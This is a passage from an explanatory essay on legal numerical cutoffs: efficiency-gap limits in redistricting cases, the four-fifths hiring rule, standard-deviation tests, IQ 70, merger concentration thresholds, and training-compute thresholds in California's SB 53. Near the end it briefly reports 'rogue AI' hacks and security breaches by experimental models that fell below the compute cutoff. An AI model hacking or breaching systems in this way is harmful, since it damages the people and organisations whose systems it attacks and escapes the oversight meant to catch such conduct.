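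Lawmakers drew new maps within days. A trial court accepted the two state legislative maps and replaced the congressional one with an interim map. On appeal, the challengers argued in the *Joint Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2022) that the trial court was right to deny the congressional map a presumption of validity. The lawmakers argued in the *Legislative Defendants-Appellants' Reply Brief* (2022) that the congressional map fell within the ranges the justices had approved. Both sides could make a case because a map's predicted gap depends on which past elections an analyst uses.

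Opponents of the state senate map complained that all four experts thought it failed a test of partisan symmetry, and that the trial court had approved it because its efficiency gap stayed within range under some vote shares. In December the Supreme Court of North Carolina reversed that approval. The reversal was consistent with treating the cutoff as a presumption that other evidence could overcome, but it meant that drawing a map to meet the cutoff gave lawmakers less certainty than they had hoped for.

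By then voters had elected two more Republican justices, turning a 4–3 Democratic majority into a 5–2 Republican one. In *Harper v. Hall* (2023), the new majority on the Supreme Court of North Carolina reheard the case and overruled the first decision. It held that the state constitution leaves partisan gerrymandering to the legislature and gives judges no manageable standard for policing it. The disputes over the metrics probably weakened the case for a cutoff, but the ruling would have removed one whether it was set at 5% or 15%. Legislators then redrew the congressional map. Voters had elected seven Republicans and seven Democrats under the interim map in 2022, and they elected ten Republicans and four Democrats under the new one in 2024.

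### Missouri moves from zero to 15%

In 2018, Missouri voters approved a constitutional amendment, known as Clean Missouri, that told a new demographer to make the difference in wasted votes "as close to 0% as practicable", as summarized in Ballotpedia's *Missouri Lobbying, Campaign Finance, and Redistricting Amendment (2020)*. The amendment set a target but no cutoff, so a map with a 3% gap might violate it if a map with a 1% gap was practicable. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Missouri voters dump never-used redistricting reforms*, no other state had used a specific formula of this kind.

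Nobody drew a map under it. Republican legislators put a replacement on the ballot in November 2020, before the next round of redistricting. Under the replacement, as reproduced on the site 50 Constitutions, the difference in wasted votes divided by all votes "shall not exceed fifteen percent". It also moved partisan fairness from the top of the list of priorities to the bottom. Opponents told the Associated Press (2020) that the plan could permit some of the most gerrymandered districts in the country.

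The opponents were right that 15% is a loose limit. Under the short formula, it would let a party with exactly half the vote take 65% of the seats, or about 106 of the 163 in the Missouri House. A party with 55% of the vote could take 75%. Wisconsin's gap of about 13% would have passed. Stephanopoulos and McGhee had found that only about one state house map in twenty exceeded even 10%, so a 15% limit would forbid almost none of the maps that legislatures had drawn.

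In one respect, though, the Missouri rule is better designed than the Wisconsin challengers' proposal. Mapmakers calculate the gap from earlier elections for governor, senator and president, so they can check a map before anyone votes under it. Griesbach had objected that a legislature could not learn a map's efficiency gap until after the first election held under it.

Call Newspapers' *Voters repeal Clean Missouri redistricting plan they enacted in 2018* reported that the replacement led 51% to 49% with 98% of precincts counted. The repeal removed the zero target before anyone could find out whether it worked. It's hard to read either vote as a judgment on the target, because both measures also changed the rules on lobbyists' gifts and campaign contributions, and the 2018 ballot summary mentioned a change in redistricting criteria without describing it.

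### The presumption in Congress

Democrats in Congress proposed the most developed version in the Freedom to Vote Act of 2021. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *What The Freedom To Vote Act Means for Partisan Gerrymandering*, the bill would have created a rebuttable presumption against a congressional map that gave one party an advantage of more than 7% or one seat, whichever was greater.

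The Brennan Center's *Analyzing Whether a Map Triggers A Rebuttable Presumption of Partisan Gerrymandering* explains how to apply the test using the efficiency gap. An analyst takes a past statewide election, calculates how many seats each party would win with a gap of zero, and compares that with how many each would have won under the new map. In Stephanopoulos and McGhee's ten-district example, a zero gap meant six seats for party A. Under the bill, the map with eight seats for party A would have been presumed unlawful, but a map with seven would not.

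The one-seat alternative matters in every state with 14 or fewer districts, because one seat there is more than 7% of the total. The table compares the bill's cutoff with the earlier proposals for congressional maps.

| State and number of seats | Stephanopoulos and McGhee (two seats) | Jackman (first election) | Freedom to Vote Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 9 | 22.2% | 12% | 11.1% |
| North Carolina, 14 | 14.3% | 12% | 7.1% |
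| Texas, 38 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 7% |
| California, 52 | 3.8% | 7.5% | 7% |

For North Carolina, the bill was much stricter than either proposal, but for the largest states it was more lenient than the two-seat rule. Its 7% figure matches the one Jackman had offered for state legislatures.

According to Election Law Blog, a state would have been barred immediately from using a map that crossed the line, unless a court eventually found that the map had neither the intent nor the effect of materially favouring a party. This would have shifted the burden of delay onto the state, since in ordinary litigation an unlawful map can stay in use for several elections before the case is resolved. Maps below the line had no safe harbour, but The Hill's *Voting bill seeks to crack down on gerrymandering* pointed out that challengers to a map with a 6% gap would face the same long court battles as before.

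The Cato Institute's *Should Congress Regulate Redistricting* attacked a presumption of this type in a federal bill, using Massachusetts as its example. Republicans there regularly win about a third of the vote. A proportional share would be three of the nine seats, while an efficiency gap of zero would give them about one and a half. A map with no Republican seats has an efficiency gap of 16.7%, above the 11.1% cutoff, so Massachusetts would have had to defend it. But such a map may be very hard to avoid, because most Republicans in the state live among Democratic neighbours. Massachusetts could probably have rebutted the presumption, but only after a court case.

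An analysis quoted by Election Law Blog found that maps drawn by legislators were much more likely to trigger the presumption than maps drawn by commissions or courts, and that both parties drew heavily biased maps when they could. This is encouraging about how often the test would have flagged the wrong maps, and better than Wisconsin's lawyer would have predicted from his list of 17, but it does not show that each flagged map was a gerrymander.

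The presumption never took effect because Senate Republicans blocked the bill in October 2021 and again in January 2022, when it was part of a larger package. Both times, supporters fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. The bill also covered voter registration, early voting and campaign finance, and the choice of 7% had little to do with its defeat.

### Utah chooses a different measure

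In 2018 Utah's voters passed Proposition 4, an initiative that banned maps that unduly favour a party. It required courts to use the best available data and methods, including measures of partisan symmetry, but set no formula or cutoff. In 2025 a state judge, Dianna Gibson, ruled that the legislature's congressional map violated the initiative and ordered a new one. According to Deseret News' *Judge throws out Utah Legislature's congressional map* (2025), legislators took her ruling to mean that Proposition 4 was too vague, and they passed S.B. 1011, a law with three tests.

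The main test was partisan bias, the older measure that the efficiency gap's proponents had wanted to replace. The law made it a mandatory pass-or-fail test. A second test compared a party's average vote share across districts with its share in the median district. The third compared the map with computer-drawn alternatives. Democratic opponents said the tests did not suit a state that leans so heavily towards one party.

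A simplified example shows why. Suppose Republicans win 60% of the vote in a state with four districts, and consider two maps:

| | Republican vote in each district | Republican seats | Seats in a simulated tie | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 45%, 65%, 65%, 65% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5% |
| Map 2 | 58%, 59%, 61%, 62% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 30% |

Simulating a tied election means subtracting ten points from the Republican vote share in every district. Map 1 then looks biased towards Republicans, because they would still win three seats. Map 2 looks perfectly balanced, although Democrats have no realistic chance of winning a seat under it. The efficiency gap instead rates Map 1 as less biased than Map 2. With Republicans at 60% of the vote, proportional representation would be hard to achieve in four districts, but Map 1 comes much closer to it.

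In November 2025 Gibson struck down both S.B. 1011 and the map legislators had drawn to satisfy it. In her order, quoted in IVN (2025), she concluded that the law in effect required "the very partisan favoritism" that voters had passed Proposition 4 to prevent. She found that the law's bias test rejected the maps that did best on the initiative's neutral criteria and passed those that did worst. No Democratic statewide candidate had led in any of the four districts of the legislature's map in any election the experts examined. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that she judged the competing maps in a more "holistic" way and chose one submitted by the challengers. She also faulted the legislators for violating Proposition 4's ban on displaying partisan data while drawing their map.

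Gibson ruled that lawmakers had unconstitutionally impaired a reform the voters had enacted. But her reasoning depended on how the bias test works in Utah, so this is the one defeat here that a better measure might have prevented. Moving the cutoff would have done little to fix a test that ranked the maps in the wrong order. The dispute over the map continued into 2026, when it reached the federal courts.

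## Cutoffs for other statistics used as evidence, and why some lasted

Of the efficiency-gap cutoffs, only Missouri's loose 15% limit took lasting effect. American courts and agencies have used cutoffs for other statistics for much longer. Four well-known ones date from 1977 to 1983, and a fifth, an IQ of 70, has mattered in death-penalty cases since 2002. All five have faced serious challenges, but only one was close to being abandoned by late 2026.

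### Hiring rates and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that it also forbids hiring requirements that disproportionately exclude one group, even unintentionally, unless the requirements are related to the job. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact or adverse impact. Title VII sets no percentage, so the agencies enforcing it needed a way to tell a serious disparity from a trivial one.

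Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 1978), four federal agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that its selection procedure is a valid test for the job, or justify it another way.

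In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, the agencies called the 80% figure a "rule of thumb" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies. They preferred a ratio to a test of statistical significance because such tests often fail to confirm even a large, real difference when an employer hires few people. These reasons support using a simple ratio but don't explain why the agencies chose 80% rather than 75%.

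Suppose an employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men. The ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule however many people applied. A significance test instead compares the difference in rates with its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. With n applicants in each group and an overall hiring rate of p, here 35%, the standard deviation is √(2p(1 − p)/n).

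| Applicants in each group | Women hired | Men hired | Ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 0.75 | 4.7 |

With ten applicants in each group, we can learn almost nothing from the difference. If every applicant had the same 35% chance of being hired, the numbers of women and men hired would differ by at least one about four times in five. With 1,000 in each group, chance would produce a difference in hiring rates this large only about three times in a million. The difference reaches two standard deviations at about 180 applicants in each group.

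The agencies made exceptions for small and large numbers. They generally wouldn't act if choosing one different person would reverse the disparity, as it would here with ten applicants in each group. They would also look at ratios above 80% if the difference was significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In their example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 94%, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

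The arrest-record example also shows a weakness in the ratio, which depends on whether an analyst counts acceptances or rejections. The employer who hired 30% of women and 40% of men rejected 70% of women and 60% of men. The men's rejection rate is 86% of the women's, so a four-fifths rule based on rejections would not flag the difference.

Passing the agencies' test did not protect an employer in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates had passed a written exam at 68% of the white rate, but the employer then promoted enough of those who passed that the overall promotion rate for Black candidates was higher than the white rate. The agencies would not usually have acted against an employer with that overall result, but the Supreme Court let the candidates who had failed the exam sue over it.

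The most serious threat to the rule came in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that employers who face liability for unequal results alone will make race-based decisions to avoid it, and that unequal results should matter only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. It also objected to the burden of proving that a test is valid, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one kind of study. These objections would apply equally to a cutoff of 75% or 85%.

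The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM 2026) responded by removing references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue its own final rescission in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

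Even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, employees can still bring disparate-impact claims, because Title VII itself provides for them. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* pointed out that the Justice Department's opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. The Guidelines do not bind the courts either. The EEOC (2026) acknowledged in its regulatory plan that under Title VII it can issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

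### Two or three standard deviations

Courts took their own rule of thumb from a case about grand juries, the panels that decide whether to indict suspects. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a man indicted for burglary in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that officials had kept Mexican Americans off the county's grand juries. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether Texas had rebutted his initial showing of discrimination.

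Officials had summoned 870 people for grand jury service over 11 years. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county, so random selection would have produced about 688 of them, but officials had summoned only 339. The standard deviation under random selection is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall of 349 was 29 standard deviations. Justice Blackmun wrote in a footnote that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The Court ruled against Texas.

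His reason was that researchers often treat results beyond about two standard deviations as statistically significant. But two and three are quite different cutoffs, because chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about once in 22 tries and a gap of more than three about once in 370. Blackmun did not have to choose between them because the gap in his case, 29 standard deviations, exceeded both. The judges in the Wisconsin efficiency-gap case avoided choosing a number for the same reason.

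Later in 1977, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* showed how much the result depends on the comparison group. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labor market included the city, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was 62, and the actual number was more than six standard deviations lower. The district argued for excluding the city, which had its own policy of recruiting Black teachers. Excluding it lowered the share to 5.7% and the expected number to 23, which put the district's hiring within two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide which labor market to use.

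Borderline cases also depend on smaller choices, such as rounding. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a federal appeals court considered a group of 192 Louisiana jurors that included 17 Black people, when random selection would have produced about 27. The court rounded the standard deviation to 5 and the shortfall to 10, which made the gap exactly two standard deviations instead of 2.03. The court did not treat this gap as suspect, because Blackmun had written "greater than two or three".

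The choice of years also matters. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner relied mainly on the grand jury of 1977 and argued that figures from 1971 to 1975 had little relevance. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider 1977 in isolation because the Supreme Court had required proof of underrepresentation over a significant period.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. An employer with 100,000 applicants in each group who hires 39.2% of one and 40% of the other has a gap of more than three standard deviations, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. The number of standard deviations helps rule out chance, while the four-fifths ratio shows whether the difference is large. A court needs both measures, though neither shows what caused the gap.

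In 1988 four justices wrote that the Supreme Court had never suggested that any particular number of standard deviations could settle whether an employee had made an initial case of discrimination. They added that the four-fifths rule had given courts only a rule of thumb. Judges still use "two or three standard deviations" as evidence in 2026. The Federal Judicial Center's statistics guide for judges has separate sections on a test's power to detect real differences, the number of tests an expert ran and other possible explanations.

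### Ten percent between state legislative districts

The Constitution requires state legislative districts to have roughly equal populations. Analysts measure a map's deviation by adding the percentage by which the largest district exceeds the average to the percentage by which the smallest falls short. If districts average 50,000 people, with 52,000 in the largest and 47,500 in the smallest, the deviation is 4% + 5% = 9%.

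In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas map with a population deviation of 9.9% and a Connecticut map with one of 7.8%, without requiring either state to justify it. Justice Brennan, dissenting, inferred that the majority had drawn a line at 10%. The Court confirmed this in *Brown v. Thomson* (1983), where it treated deviations below 10% as generally minor and required states to justify larger ones. It tolerated minor deviations to give states room for policies such as keeping towns and counties whole. The Court based the 10% figure on deviations it had already allowed, rather than on evidence about how much inequality harms voters.

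*Brown* also showed how weak the presumption against larger deviations could be. Wyoming's map had a deviation of 89%. The state had given its least populated county its own seat, but the deviation would still have been 66% without that seat. The Court upheld the seat 5–4 because Wyoming had consistently kept its counties whole and the challengers had objected only to that one county's representation.

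Georgia's Democratic legislators later treated 10% as a safe harbour. They drew maps for both chambers with population deviations of 9.98%, putting too few people in districts in Democratic areas and too many in Republican ones. A federal court struck down both maps because Georgia had no legitimate reason for the deviations, and staying under 10% did not excuse a deliberate effort to favour one party. The Supreme Court affirmed without a full opinion in *Cox v. Larios* (2004).

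In 2016 the justices said that such challenges would rarely succeed, and unanimously upheld an Arizona map with a deviation of 8.8%. They ruled that challengers to a map under 10% must show that illegitimate aims probably explain its deviations. If the deviation is above 10%, the state has to defend the map. These rules still applied in 2026.

The Court tolerates a population deviation of nearly 10% in state legislative maps but almost none in congressional maps, even though the statistic is the same. On the same day as *Brown*, it struck down a New Jersey congressional map with a deviation of about 0.7%. The map's defenders argued that the districts were effectively equal because the census itself contained larger errors. The Court answered that the census was still the best count available, and it refused to treat any avoidable deviation as too small to matter.

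### An IQ of 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, but it largely left states to define the condition. Alabama's definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulty with everyday skills (which courts call adaptive deficits), and signs of both problems before age 18. The IQ cutoff comes from the way psychologists scale the tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below average, and about 2.3% of people score lower.

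Florida used an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff, so a prisoner who scored above it could not present other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and the state courts rejected his claim. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four because Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and had ignored the score's margin of error.

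Psychologists express that margin as a standard error of measurement, which estimates how much a person's score would vary if they took the test repeatedly under the same conditions. For many IQ tests it is about 2.5 points, so a score of 71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66 to 76. After *Hall*, states had to let a prisoner present other evidence if the interval reached 70 or below. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the justices applied this rule to a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79.

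In practice, this meant that a court must consider more evidence when a score is about 75 or lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people at or below the cutoff roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%. The allowance deliberately favours the prisoner. Someone who scores 71 probably has a true score above 70, but the Court was unwilling to risk executing a disabled person because of a small measurement error. There is still a sharp cutoff at about 75, but a score at or below it only requires the court to consider other evidence.

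*Hall* did not settle what to do when a prisoner has several IQ scores. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, scored 75, 74, 72, 74 and 78. The lowest score had an error range of 69 to 75. A federal judge called Smith's a "close case", considered his school records and everyday abilities, and found him intellectually disabled although no score was 70 or below.

As Justice Sotomayor recounted in her concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Alabama suggested several ways to combine Smith's scores. A court could take the median, which is 74, the average, which is 74.6, or the highest, which is 78. It could also look at where the error ranges overlap, or calculate a composite score, which compares Smith's average with other people's averages. Averages vary less than single scores, so his composite would be lower than his average. If the tests correlated with one another at 0.8,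 it would be about 72.

All of these figures are above 70, but they differ in how strongly they support Smith's claim. If the errors on the five tests were independent, averaging the scores would shrink the margin of error to about two points either way, and 70 would fall outside it. But the Court had warned in *Hall* that a flawed test, or the same mistake in administering it, can repeatedly produce similar wrong scores. Experts also disagree about the direction of the error. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that the true score may be lower than a cluster of scores near the boundary, while the main dissent cited research that higher scores are more informative.

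On May 21, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the ruling for Smith in place. The vote was five to four, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Justice Alito complained in dissent that a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge believed. Justice Sotomayor replied that none of the experts, including Alabama's, had used any of the methods the state now proposed, and that lower courts did not disagree about the question. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists the question as unresolved.

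### Market concentration and mergers

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is. Analysts square each company's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab.

The Justice Department built its 1982 merger guidelines around this index. It called a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and said it would probably challenge a merger there that added at least 100 points. It said 1,800 corresponded roughly to a combined share of 70% for the four largest companies, an older measure of concentration. In 1992 the Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) turned this into a presumption that such a merger was likely to increase market power. In 2010 they raised the threshold to 2,500 and the required increase to more than 200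 points, to reflect the mergers they had actually been challenging. In 2023 they returned to 1,800 and 100, saying the original figures better matched both the law and the risk to competition.

In a market with six companies whose shares are 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, a merger between two of the smallest would raise the index by 200, from 2,000 to 2,200. Under the 1982 guidelines, the Justice Department would probably have challenged the merger. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies might have scrutinized it but would not have presumed it harmful. Under the 2023 guidelines, they would presume it unlawful.

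Companies can rebut the presumption, and Kiplinger's *Federal Agencies Finalize Antitrust Guidelines* reports that the final 2023 guidelines preserved that right. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit allowed a merger of drilling-equipment makers that raised the index from about 2,900 to about 4,300. The buyers were sophisticated, new competitors could enter, and annual sales were so small that market shares were unstable. Citeline's *More Pharma Mergers Will Be Presumed Anticompetitive Under New FTC/DOJ Guidelines* warned that the agencies might have trouble winning the additional cases a lower threshold would produce.

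The two sides in a merger case often disagree about the boundaries of the market. If the six companies' real market includes foreign suppliers and is twice as large, each company's share is halved, and the merger adds 50 points instead of 200. *Hazelwood* involved a similar dispute over which teachers to count. The guidelines' cutoffs do not include any margin for such uncertainty.

The 2023 values remained in place after a change of administration. The FTC's new Republican chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejected calls to restore the 2010 guidelines, citing stability, according to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. The Global Legal Post also said the decision gave businesses continuity.

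### Which features helped the cutoffs last

| Statistic and cutoff | Reason given | Legal effect | Main dispute | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of hiring rates: four-fifths (1978) | Directs enforcement towards serious disparities | Employer must justify its procedure | Whether unequal results alone can create liability | EEOC preparing to rescind; courts can still hear claims |
| Gap from random selection: two or three standard deviations (1977) | Convention among researchers | Evidence against chance | Whom to compare, and over what period | Still in use |
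| Population deviation of state legislative districts: 10% (1983) | Leaves room for minor deviations | State must justify its map | Whether a map below 10% is safe | Still in force |
| IQ: 70 (2002) | Two standard deviations below average | One part of the definition; conclusive in Florida until 2014 | Measurement error | In use with an allowance for error; multiple scores unresolved |
| Concentration index: 1,800 (1982), 2,500 (2010), 1,800 (2023) | Linked to an older measure, then adjusted to practice and experience | Likely challenge in 1982; merger presumed harmful since 1992 | Boundaries of the market | 2023 values retained |

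The table suggests that a cutoff lasts longer when it creates a presumption rather than deciding the case, when the law allows for measurement error, and when some institution can revise it. The first condition fits the cases best. Florida lost when it treated an IQ cutoff of 70 as conclusive, but 70 remains part of the definition of intellectual disability in states such as Alabama. Georgia's legislators lost when they assumed that population deviations under 10% were guaranteed to be legal, but courts kept the 10% presumption after striking down their maps. The Federal Communications Commission's 30% limit on cable companies was conclusive, and courts rejected it twice.

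Allowances for measurement error explain less about why some cutoffs lasted. Only the IQ cases require a formal allowance. The four-fifths rule has exceptions for small numbers, and counting standard deviations is a way to allow for chance. But the 10% rule and the concentration index have lasted for more than forty years with no stated margin of error. The near-zero tolerance for congressional districts is just as old, and the Court adopted it after expressly considering errors in the census. An allowance for error probably matters most when the measurement is noisy and a mistake is irreversible, as in a death-penalty case.

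The power to revise a cutoff can help or harm it. The merger agencies revised theirs twice and kept the index in use, though the 10% rule survived without any revision. The EEOC was using its power over the Guidelines to get rid of them. The four-fifths rule had most of the protections in this pattern: a weak legal effect, exceptions for unreliable data and agencies that could adjust it. These did little to preserve it once the government rejected liability for unequal results. North Carolina's 7% safe harbour for electoral maps also had a weak legal effect, since it was only a presumption. It lasted little more than a year before new judges rejected the legal claim behind it.

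In 2025 and 2026, the same administration kept the merger thresholds but not the four-fifths rule. The new antitrust officials still accepted that highly concentrated markets threaten competition, so they had little reason to discard the thresholds. Whether a cutoff lasts seems to depend more on continued agreement about the legal duty behind it than on any detail of its design.

These five examples can't show that presumptions generally last longer. They are well known partly because they lasted, and people have less reason to attack a cutoff that decides little. Wyoming kept a map with a deviation almost nine times the 10% cutoff, and the drilling-equipment makers merged at more than twice the concentration threshold. That flexibility may have helped the cutoffs last, but it also made them less useful for predicting how a case would end.

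Some conclusive cutoffs have also lasted, including one for mergers. Companies planning a merger must notify the government if the deal exceeds a certain size, unless an exemption applies. Congress introduced this rule in 1976 and now requires the FTC to adjust the amount each year for changes in gross national product. The main threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). Companies whose deal exceeds the threshold cannot avoid filing by showing that the merger is harmless. But the filing only starts a review, so the threshold can be strict without determining whether the merger goes ahead.

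## Choosing what to measure in AI law: compute, capability or company size

Companies planning a merger know the deal's value before they sign, and the government can check that figure against their contracts. California's lawmakers wanted similar qualities in the definitions that decide which AI models and developers SB 53 covers. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update those definitions. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them, how simple it is to work that out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

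Besides meeting all three criteria, a useful measure must be related to danger. The number of letters in a model's name is knowable in advance, simple and easy for anyone to check, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the size of the company that made it.

### The case for training compute

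*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best measure available for a first filter. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips it uses, their speed and how long they run. One of Nvidia's A100 chips, at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. Developers have to budget for chips, so they can estimate the total before training starts. Afterwards, a cloud company that rented out the chips can confirm how much computing they did without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out most small companies.

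This helps only if compute is related to capability. Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data such as text. More compute lowers the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and more people come to depend on them. Each step in this argument is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an "even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

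The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks training compute is too crude a measure. In a 2024 paper, she questioned whether it tracks risk at all well and warned that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what the thresholds are for. If a cutoff only decides which models regulators look at more closely, the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork and testing. That is a good answer to over-inclusion but a much weaker one to under-inclusion, because regulators never look more closely at a dangerous model below the cutoff.

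### More capability from the same training run

Several techniques raise a model's capability without a matching rise in its counted compute. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lists some more efficient designs, such as "mixture of experts" models, in which each input passes through only a few of the model's parts, so training takes fewer operations. Google DeepMind's Griffin model performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text.

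Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually added only about 1% to a model's total training compute. With a 5-fold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, though fine-tuning would raise its official count to only 2.02 × 10^25.

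Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a large model, then trains a small one on its outputs, giving the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 10^25, the small one is well below California's cutoff, although making it required a training run at three times that cutoff. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that California's law does not address distillation. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, also covered models distilled from models above its cutoff. A clause like New York's needs its own minimum, or it will cover models small enough to run on a phone. It also makes coverage harder to check, because someone has to find out whose outputs a company trained on.

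Users can add computation too, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. For a mathematical proof or code, a computer can often identify the attempt that worked. None of this computation counts as training, so a customer with more chips can get a more capable system from the same model.

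Some developers are better at these techniques than others, so lawmakers can't solve the problem just by lowering the number. Suppose company A gets three times as much out of each operation as company B. A's model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is then as capable as a B model with 1.8 × 10^26. California's cutoff misses A's model but covers a weaker one that B trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Lowering the cutoff enough to cover A's model would also bring in much weaker models from B. This is a milder form of the fault in Utah's partisan-bias test, which ranked electoral maps in the wrong order. Heim and Koessler consider using "effective compute", which adjusts for efficiency. They accept that it's a better proxy, but it is much harder to measure.

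### What McCandlish's disclosure adds

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, in some cases considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, not only more compute. He also said that relying on the 10^26 cutoff had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside regulation.

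Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had already reported in September that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The Korean journalist 진 (2026), in *클로드, 생각보다 훨씬 적은 칩으로 학습*, wrote that a recent California government review had found security breaches by powerful experimental models that companies did not have to report, because the models were below the compute cutoff. When lawmakers passed SB 53, they expected that models behind the frontier might one day need another law, but McCandlish's statement means that some models at the frontier were already below the cutoff.

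McCandlish's statement is much less helpful for choosing a new threshold, because it gives no figures for individual models and so doesn't show whether Anthropic's strongest ones were above or below 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, thought that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than that. If they did, California's cutoff still covers the most powerful models, and the gap is just below them.

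McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. backslashN reported a later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other work after the main run. It is still unclear whether a distilled model's total includes any of the computation behind the larger model it learned from. Including it could put the distilled model over the threshold. McCandlish's statement covers only Anthropic, which he believed trained more efficiently than its rivals, though he said the company had no access to their figures. He still regarded compute as an important foundation for AI development, so he was not dismissing it as a proxy.

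The disclosure did weaken the claim that compute is easy to check. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its Opus 4 models, but now concluded that some of them were probably below 10^26. If so, a careful outsider had been wrong by a factor of at least three and had put those models above the legal threshold when they were below it. Labs usually keep these totals secret from competitors. A cloud company could verify them, as Heim and Koessler say, but the public and most researchers don't have its records.

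### Turning a test score into a legal line

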